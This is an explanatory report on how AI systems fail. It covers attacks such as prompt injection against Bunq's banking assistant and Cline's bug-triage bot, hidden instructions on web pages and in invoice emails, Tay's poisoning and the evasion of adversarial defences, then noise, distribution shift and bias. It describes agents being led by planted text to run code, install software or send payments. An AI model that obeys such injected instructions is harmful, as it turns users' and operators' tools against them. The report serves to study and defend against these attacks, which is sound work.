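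*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) shows how little an attack can require. The testers sent €0.02 to an account at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and put an instruction in the payment's description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the description and could treat it as a command. This produced a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app, with no malicious software on the customer's phone. The two testers work for Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from publicity about such weaknesses.

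The damage from an attack depends on what the model can do. An assistant that only writes text can mislead its user, but one that can make payments or run commands may carry out the attacker's instructions itself.

### Six databases, six incidents

In November 2023 Tuovinen and Halunen searched for attacks that had done real harm. A case had to meet four criteria:

- Incident: a reliable source reports a real event.
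- Intrusion: somebody deliberately exploited a weakness.
- Impact: the event did demonstrable harm.
- Intelligence: the weakness was in an AI component of the system.

They searched AIID, AIAAIC, AVID and the "Where in the World is AI?" map, along with two general cybersecurity collections: the US government's list of exploited software flaws and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. They read every AVID entry and every harmful case on the map. In the other collections, they used keywords such as "attack" and "poison" to find candidates.

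Six incidents met all four criteria. Another 27 met three of them fully and the fourth in part, and eight might have qualified if the databases had contained more detail. None of these cases came from the two cybersecurity collections. The AIID and AIAAIC together had around 2,050 entries at about that time, so even all 41 cases would be only about 2% of them.

One of the six was Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that appears in both the AIID and MITRE ATLAS. Microsoft designed it to learn from conversations with the public and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Trolls deliberately fed it inflammatory material, and it began to post hate speech to other users. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tuovinen and Halunen call this poisoning, though the attackers needed no technical skill and didn't break into anything; they only talked to the bot, as Microsoft had invited people to do.

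Another was a fraud on a Chinese local government's tax system, which used facial recognition to control access. The fraudsters got in with a "camera hijack", in which a device feeds the software prepared footage instead of a live picture. They then issued fraudulent invoices, and Tuovinen and Halunen put the proceeds at $77 million. The recognition model may have matched the face correctly. The attack worked because the system accepted the footage as live, and training the model on adversarial examples would not have prevented that.

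In the other four cases:

- Facebook users made small changes to posts about COVID-19 to get disinformation past its filters.
- A coordinated group uploaded many versions of a suicide video to TikTok so that its moderation software would miss some.
- People used prompt injection to make remoteli.io, a Twitter bot, follow arbitrary instructions.
- Somebody replaced a software component that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, depends on with a malicious one.

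The count of six is generous, and a stricter count would be four, excluding the PyTorch and remoteli.io cases. The PyTorch attack exploited ordinary software distribution, and a library isn't an AI component just because people build AI with it. In the remoteli.io case, the harm was that a bot behaved in ways its owner hadn't intended.

Most of the 27 partial matches were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Tuovinen and Halunen suspect that real attacks were still uncommon, but they acknowledge that some may have been hidden by victims, recorded elsewhere, or missed by their keyword search.

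### Real attackers take the cheapest route

As Tuovinen and Halunen describe them, none of the six cases involved computing a gradient. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had already argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that this is normal. They looked through the AIID and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that criminals had been using for decades.

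The explanation is economic, since attackers have no reason to use mathematical methods when something that takes less money or effort works. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, but the third-placed team was the first to finish and the winning team was the last. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, yet of the 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences that the researchers reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

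Real systems are also harder to attack than laboratory ones. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, some without machine learning, and didn't respond immediately, so a spammer couldn't easily tell which change had worked. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the six most-studied kinds of attack could all occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that real attackers rarely have.

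This evidence can miss successful attacks. The phishing study examined pages that the detector was unsure about, but Goodfellow and colleagues' altered images made a network give wrong answers with high confidence, so a successful adversarial page might never have reached the experts. The AIID would also leave out any attack that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their presentation by admitting that they couldn't yet prove their claim.

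*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this claim for network security, stating that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection software. It cites the earlier researchers for this rather than reporting a new search.

Krawczyk and colleagues cite larger figures, from one dataset of 500 adversarial attacks and another of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios. Both datasets are based at least partly on ATLAS, which includes researchers' exercises as well as crimes, so neither figure is a count of harmful attacks.

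### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Agents gave attackers a more worthwhile target. The clearest case is Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an AI system to sort bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the AI system could run commands on the machine it ran on. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), a stranger could write a report whose text made the system run the stranger's code. The stranger could then use shared storage to get into a separate process that held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

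A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the AI system within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity, a company that monitors software releases, reported some 4,000 downloads.

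The harm was modest. The altered version installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a user's emails in the case described earlier. Cline calls OpenClaw a legitimate program and says no user data was taken. But thousands of people may have received an agent they hadn't asked for, and the intruder could have installed something much worse. Prompt injection was only the first step, and the attack would have failed if the two processes had not shared storage or if Cline had deleted the right credential.

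Other recent cases are easy to confuse with this one. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in a marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that it created a lasting backdoor into the user's computer and sent out details of the machine. The attack was serious, but it didn't require deceiving a model, and the attackers could have tampered with software that contains no AI in the same way.

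A week earlier, the security company Forever Security had described an instruction file found in a Downloads folder that was meant to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, implies that the attack worked, but *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports only an attempt.

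Fraudsters have made similar attempts. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent to financial controllers in October 2026 that contained fake invoices for around $88,000 and hidden instructions for any AI agent that read the message. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

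Researchers still demonstrate attacks often. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four demonstrations in about ten days of July 2026. In one, a rival browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's email. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers another test, in which a harmless-looking code project could lead Claude Code to give an outsider control of the computer.

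Applying Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria to these cases separates them fairly well:

| Case | Who did it | What is established | Was an AI component exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline release, February 2026 | Unknown attacker | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads | Yes, as the first step |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Unknown attacker | Backdoored copies on offer for about 11 hours | No |
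| Instruction file for Codex, October 2026 | Unknown attacker | Attempt to install malware | Yes, if it worked |
| Invoice emails, October 2026 | Fraudsters | Attempted payment fraud | Yes, if an agent obeyed |
| Bunq assistant, April 2026 | Security testers | Demonstration | Yes |
| Forged clicks in a browser, July 2026 | Security researchers | Demonstration | Mostly no, because the extension failed to check the click |

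Only the Cline release comes close to meeting all four criteria, and its impact was small.

The best evidence on how common the attempts are comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. They found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Adding two sources that scan the internet for servers brought the total to about 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. Around 70% of these instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

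Many of the people who wrote these instructions weren't criminals. About 4,000 of the instructions were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and about 3,000 to expose automated visitors. Another 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation, for example by telling the model to treat the page as the authority on its subject. The search will have missed instructions in unusual wording, which a careful criminal would use.

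Adversarial examples computed from gradients are still almost absent from the public record, as the older finding of rarity would suggest, but attempts at prompt injection are now routine. The figure of six for real harm is out of date, since Kumar and colleagues' agent registry alone has 92 attacks that did harm. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a case needs only to involve an agent to enter the registry, so an attack like the one on the Claude Code extension might qualify. Attacks are also still a small part of the wider record, and adversarial prompting played a part in only 19 of the 499 generative-AI incidents discussed earlier.

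### Why a defence can pass its tests and still fail

The oldest defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new ones throughout training and cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher, as expected from the arithmetic of the simple model. But the 17.9% applies only to the one-step attack used in training, and the network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%.

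Some later defences appeared stronger because they made the gradient useless to attackers. If a system rounds every input before passing it to the model, a tiny change usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails. But the model is as fragile as before, and an attacker can recover a useful gradient by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and got round seven of them with methods like this.

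An attack designed around the details of a particular defence is called *adaptive*. Researchers were still arguing about what counts as adaptive in 2024, when *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reported that correcting a single line of code broke a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that they had tested it against several attacks and reported the worst result. The critics answered that a fixed set of attacks, however long, isn't adaptive, and that hundreds of papers already offer protection against fixed sets. The critics have the better argument, because anyone can study a published defence and attack it with methods its developers didn't test.

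Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the prompt injection instructions in their collection. A filter that recognised those templates would stop nearly all of these instructions, but an attacker could get past it by rephrasing.

How a system presents a page to a model affects how often the model follows instructions planted in it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages with planted instructions. When the models received only plain text, some of the smaller ones complied up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, so that a hidden comment still looked like a comment, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

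Those rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The trials also used instructions that were already on the web and that nobody had tuned to the 13 models, so a determined attacker could probably do better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses software to search for wording that works, adapting two automatic search methods to agents that handle email, banking and travel. It also cites a large competition in which agents from every model family remained vulnerable, although attacks developed on freely downloadable models often failed on the most advanced ones. Reusing an attack on another model is therefore harder than it was with the early image classifiers, but this matters less to an attacker who can test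 directly on the target.

Since no filter or training method stops every attack, developers also try to limit what a successful one can do. Hoffmann recommends assuming that parts of an AI system will be compromised, and not letting an important decision depend on a single input. Cline changed its set-up along these lines. Any future automation that reads strangers' reports will be unable to run commands, and the company no longer keeps long-lived credentials for the channel the attacker used. A malicious report might still fool the model, but the attacker would gain far less from it.

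Partial defences are also worth having, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, because most real attackers have limited knowledge and money. A filter for the wording of known attacks will stop many of the people who copy an instruction from the web, but it doesn't justify letting an agent approve an $88,000 invoice.

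## Why do noise and unfamiliar conditions cause failures?

A model can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it, for example when a camera faces a low sun, a clerk scans a creased form, or a hospital installs software built from other hospitals' records. Developers can test for conditions like these in advance, but they still miss some failures, partly because nobody can list every condition a system will meet, and partly because an ordinary test score can hide a known weakness.

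### Noise, corruption and shift

*Random noise*, such as the grain in a photograph taken in dim light, changes each part of an input independently, while *natural corruption* changes many parts together. For example, fog brightens a whole scene, blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and a bad scan tilts every line of a page.

The simple stop-sign model from the discussion of attacks shows why this matters. It had 1,000 dots with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and it reported a stop sign because the picture scored 0.6, above the threshold of zero. Suppose 400 of the weights are positive and 600 negative, and a disturbance changes every dot by 0.04. Random grain of that strength typically moves the score by only about 0.13, because most of the effects cancel, so the model still reports the sign. Haze that brightens every dot moves the score by

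(400 − 600) × 0.1 × 0.04 = −0.8

and the model misses the sign. Natural corruption can therefore do far more damage than random noise of the same size, though less than a deliberate attack.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Each input may be perfectly clear. A speech recogniser trained mostly on American voices faces a shift in Glasgow, even if the recordings are excellent. Statisticians write the probability of meeting an input x whose right answer is y as

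P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

and either factor can change. More night driving changes P(x), the mix of inputs. In early 2020, P(y | x) changed for any program that sorted messages by topic, because "corona" had usually meant a beer and now usually meant a virus. Fog can count as both corruption and shift if the training images came from a sunny place.

### One detector, two scores

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 98% of daytime images and 80% of night-time ones. The developer's test set is 95% daytime, so the detector scores

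0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%

A delivery company then installs it in vans that do half their driving at night:

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%

The error rate has risen from 2.9% to 11%, even though nobody has changed the detector and it works as well at each time of day as it did before.

With separate scores for day and night, the company would have seen the problem, but the night score might have been imprecise. A test set of 1,000 images would include only 50 taken at night. If the detector got 40 of those right, its true accuracy at night could plausibly be anywhere between about 67% and 89%. If the test set has no images of snow, the company can't use it to measure how well the detector works in snow.

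### How a model learns the wrong cue

In the van example, the detector is worse in the dark. A model can also do badly in new conditions because it learned something that was true only of its training data.

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Very ill patients can't walk to the X-ray room, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on 450 of the 500 pneumonia images and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so a rule that treats it as a sign of pneumonia is right 90% of the time. The signs in the lungs are faint and varied, so suppose the best rule based on them is right 85% of the time.

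The mark is the better predictor, and training does not distinguish a symptom from a coincidence, so the model will come to depend heavily on the mark. A test set from the same hospital has the same marks, so the model's score will look excellent. At a second hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, a model that relied only on the mark would call every patient ill. At a third, whose machines print no mark, it would make the worse error of calling every patient healthy.

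Some misleading cues are much harder to notice than a mark in the corner. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which traces of how a camera captured an image, or how software processed it, affected a model's predictions more than what the image showed. It also describes an older finding that many image classifiers recognise objects by surface texture more than by shape. Texture is a good cue in sharp photographs, but blur removes fine detail first, so these classifiers do badly on blurred images whose outlines a person can still easily recognise.

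### How researchers score damaged images

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern for corruption benchmarks in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They used software to damage the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 15 types of damage included grain, motion blur, frost, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers were supposed to train on clean images and use the damaged ones only for testing, because testing a model on types of damage it was trained on shows little about how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

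Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so a plain average would let the hardest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, with E as the error rate at each severity s from 1 to 5:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for the model / [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for AlexNet

The *mean corruption error* is the average over all the corruptions:

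mCE = [CE(1) + … + CE(15)] / 15

If a model's five error rates on fog add up to 250% and AlexNet's add up to 400%, the model's corruption error on fog is 62.5%. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can improve its mCE by getting better at clean photographs, even if damage to the images still adds as much error as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images. By that measure, robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate networks that followed it. These scores are now dated, but researchers still use the same method. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images against 20 kinds of damage, most of them at five severities.

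### Where newer vision models stand

The most detailed recent results come from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested vision-language models, which take an image with a written question and reply in words. They altered the images in 49 ways, most at three severities, which gave 133 settings. The main comparison covered nine models from four families whose weights anyone can download. On unaltered images from MMBench, a test whose questions depend heavily on what the picture shows, the models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly.

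Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mildest image alteration settings lowered performance by no more than one percentage point. But every model lost more than 26 points on at least one setting, and the largest loss was 33.9 points. The largest losses came from resampling an image to a higher resolution and from warping it slightly, as if it were printed on rubber. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their highest severity.

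These models often guess well without the picture, which makes the size of a loss hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues therefore compared each loss with what the image had contributed in the first place:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no image)

One model, Molmo2-8B, scored 88.4% with clean images and 40.0% with none, so the images added 48.4 points. Damaging them lowered its score by as much as 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge, the images added only 7.1 points for one of the smaller models, and damaging them raised its average score by about half a point. A difference that small on 532 questions could easily be chance.

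Their main finding is that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to read. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", like looking through a bathroom window, lowered them by 8.1. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers set the "mild" and "severe" levels separately for each kind of damage. Still, a person who finds a few images readable by eye hasn't shown that a model can read them. A programmer might also enlarge images as a routine step without thinking of it as damage.

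Larger models weren't consistently more robust. A 14-billion-parameter InternVL model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 9.0% of the settings, compared with 3.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study didn't include the leading commercial systems, so it can't show whether they have the same weakness.

### Driving into the sun

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to supervise it. Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated, so the system can warn the driver.

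The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either didn't detect that its view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In the crashes NHTSA learned of through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

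The suspected defect is the lack of a warning. No camera can see through thick dust, but a car that detects the problem early can hand control to the driver while there is still time to brake. A late alert is almost useless because people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works. Hoffmann notes that in many of the driver-assistance crashes NHTSA had investigated earlier, the system gave up control less than a second before impact.

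Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

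That month the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They included how far away the cars can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun, and how many seconds pass between an obstruction and an alert. The agency also demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The deadline was 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, which cited the electric-car site Electrek. The article described an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA had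 announced neither by early December 2026.

Nine crashes don't show that FSD is more dangerous than human drivers in sun glare, which also blinds people. The agency needs to know how far the cars drove to make that comparison, so it requested monthly mileage in each driving mode in its July letter. The count is probably too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from finding such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

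### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals could switch it on without first testing it on their own patients.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

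At the alert level the team examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors who receive that many false alarms may well start to ignore the real ones.

Different patients and different record-keeping can both weaken a model like this, but they may not explain the whole gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two were partly measuring different things. The cause of the gap hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, because either way the developer's figure poorly predicted how well the alarm would find sick patients in Michigan.

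### Typing errors, rewording and padding

The text given to language models can also be noisy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard sets of exam-style questions without changing the right answers. They added typing errors, odd spacing, quotation marks, blank lines and irrelevant context such as a persona, and had another model paraphrase the questions. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

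The table gives the accuracy that four of the models lost, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Errors in words and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake, because each one reflects the most harmful change of its type. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on one widely used benchmark. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and would probably have done better with more. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The small losses from paraphrasing are hard to interpret, because a model that rewrites a question may tidy it up in a way a hurried person wouldn't.

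Letting a model reason step by step helped surprisingly little. With three of the most harmful word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points without this reasoning and 2.38 with it. Combining two changes could be much more harmful than either alone, and some pairs cut a small Qwen model's accuracy by around 45%.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording. Their formula divides the variance of right and wrong answers into a part due to the question and a part due to its phrasing:

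total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. It was around half for most of the downloadable models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The score can be high even when wording affects few of the answers. Suppose a model always gets eight questions out of ten right, and gets each of the other two right in half of their wordings. Its accuracy is 90%, so the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.09, or 56%. Wording affects only a fifth of the questions, but it accounts for most of the variance because the model always gets the rest right. Chance differences between runs also count as brittleness here, since the researchers ran each test once.

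Even so, a single type of change altered the ranking of six downloadable models in 63% of cases. A model that leads by two points on a clean benchmark may therefore be the wrong choice for messy questions.

Typing errors also cause failures in languages other than English. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated the typing errors people make on different languages' keyboards and tested 18 downloadable models. Both large and small models lost accuracy, and adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust.

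### Irrelevant and misleading documents

Extra text can do more damage than spelling mistakes. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added various distractions to eleven kinds of task and reported these average scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers added | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 |
| Random documents | 70.8 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 |
| "Hard negatives": text that looks relevant but doesn't help | 48.0 |

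The plain mean of the eleven scores fell from 80.2 in the top row to 57.0 in the bottom row. The published averages are lower, but they also show a large drop. The drop varied widely across the scores. With hard negatives, the score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0, while the score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. This may be because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about documents requires the model to choose which ones to rely on.

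*MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work finding that some off-topic documents can improve a model's answers, and says the harm from extra text depends on how it relates to the question. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) found that scores fell gradually, but not in a straight line, as the number of irrelevant documents grew. The paper suggests that a distraction can send the model's reasoning in the wrong direction early on, and that the model then doesn't recover. Models given documents also often dropped a line of reasoning that would have worked without them.

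This has a direct bearing on commercial products, because many of them retrieve documents before answering. Of the 150 failures in such products that Paul and Nandy collected, three of the most common types involve a mismatch or noisy material:

| Failure | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The search index was out of date or no longer matched the rest of the system | 10.7% | 16 |
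| Users' questions differed from the documents the system was built to search | 7.3% | 11 |
| The model invented an answer from noisy retrieved text | 8.0% | 12 |

Together they make up about a quarter of the collection. The middle row is ordinary distribution shift. The top row is slightly different because the engineers changed or neglected part of their own system, but the language model still received documents unlike those it should have.

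Some of these failures would be easy to catch with the right measurement. At the company whose mismatched index went unnoticed for nine days, the average similarity between questions and retrieved documents had dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. Paul and Nandy's test system blocked documents when that average was below 0.62. A similar rule at the company would probably have caught the problem on the first day. But it wouldn't catch hard negatives, because they score well on similarity.

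### Why catalogues rarely name noise as the cause

The AIID may understate how often noise harms people, because noise is hard to prove as the cause of an incident. By Hoffmann's count, the database has at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. In such a case, a journalist can establish who was arrested, which match the software returned and that it was wrong. To show that noise was the cause, the journalist would also need the image that police gave the software, and evidence that a sharper image of the same person would have produced a different result. Police departments and vendors seldom let anyone run that test.

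The categories don't help much either. Hoffmann's broad "AI failure" category has no separate place to record that glare caused a crash, even if the annotator knew it. MIT's closest label, "lack of capability or robustness", covers both models that can't do a task at all and models that fail only in difficult conditions, such as rain. GMF includes the technical cause, but news articles seldom give one.

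Failures caused by noise also make weak stories, because they usually have neither a culprit, as an attack does, nor an identifiable group of victims, as a biased system does. If poor scans cause a thousand small billing errors at a thousand different clinics, probably none of them will be recorded as an incident.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much anyone can learn from the compulsory federal crash reports, because the published versions are redacted. NHTSA was able to connect nine Tesla crashes with poor visibility because it could demand the company's own data and analysis. It learned of seven of the crashes through compulsory reports or the press, and of the other two from Tesla. None came from a driver's complaint to the agency.

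## How do biased predictions arise, and how are they measured?

Predictions are biased only if their errors or effects fall systematically harder on one group than on another. Measuring bias therefore requires comparing many predictions and deciding what should be equal across the groups. By contrast, a sharper photograph might show whether blur caused a single false face match.

### Where the bias comes from

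Developers seldom intend to treat groups differently. Bias usually enters through ordinary decisions about which data to collect and what to predict.

One cause is unrepresentative data. Training reduces the average error, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has little influence on the result. Suppose a model could settle on either of two rules. Rule A is right for 96% of the majority and 70% of the minority, and rule B is right for 94% of both. If the minority supplies 5% of the examples, rule A scores

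0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 70% = 94.7%

and beats rule B's 94%, so training favours the rule that fails nearly a third of the minority. If the minority supplied 20% of the examples, rule A would score only 90.8% and training would favour rule B.

The labels can also record past discrimination. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

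Differences in policing distort arrest records in a similar way. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but the police arrest 60% of the offenders in one and 40% in the other. The records will show offending rates of 18% and 12%. A model trained on them will rate the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier than the second, and a test against records from the same police force will seem to confirm this. Removing neighbourhood as an input may not help, because the number of previous arrests is distorted in the same way.

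A system may also be used on people it wasn't built for, which is a form of distribution shift. Face recognition software reports a match when two faces' similarity score exceeds a threshold, which developers often choose using their own test images. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, warns that if a customer uses the software on a group whose faces it confuses more often, false matches will be more common than the customer expects.

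### When cost stands in for need

The hardest cause of bias to spot is a poor proxy for what the model is meant to predict. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find the patients who most needed programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Need is difficult to measure, so the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which is generally higher for sicker people.

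In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm using records from a large hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Choosing patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

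The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. A developer who checked only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had data on the patients' health. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing the target reduced the bias by 84%, which adding more of the same data would not have done.

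### Three meanings of "equal"

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and three matter most for the disputes below. Suppose a program flags some people as high risk.

*Demographic parity* means that it flags the same share of each group:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

This measure doesn't depend on whether the flags are correct. It is useful when the recorded outcomes are not trusted, as with past hiring decisions, but it would require a cancer test to flag equal shares of two groups even if one group had twice the cancer rate of the other.

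*Equal error rates* means that people with the same true outcome face the same chance of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. There are two conditions:

P(flagged | no event, A) = P(flagged | no event, B)

P(not flagged | event, A) = P(not flagged | event, B)

The first compares false positive rates and the second false negative rates. The "event" might be a new crime or a disease.

*Equal predictive value* means that a flag is equally reliable for both groups:

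P(event | flagged, A) = P(event | flagged, B)

The two sides of this equation are the groups' positive predictive values, or PPVs. A group's PPV is the share of its flagged members who have the event. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both involve false alarms, but the false positive rate is the share of members without the event who are flagged.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. US courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions, and it became the best-known example of the court tools that Wing's essay called biased. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida.

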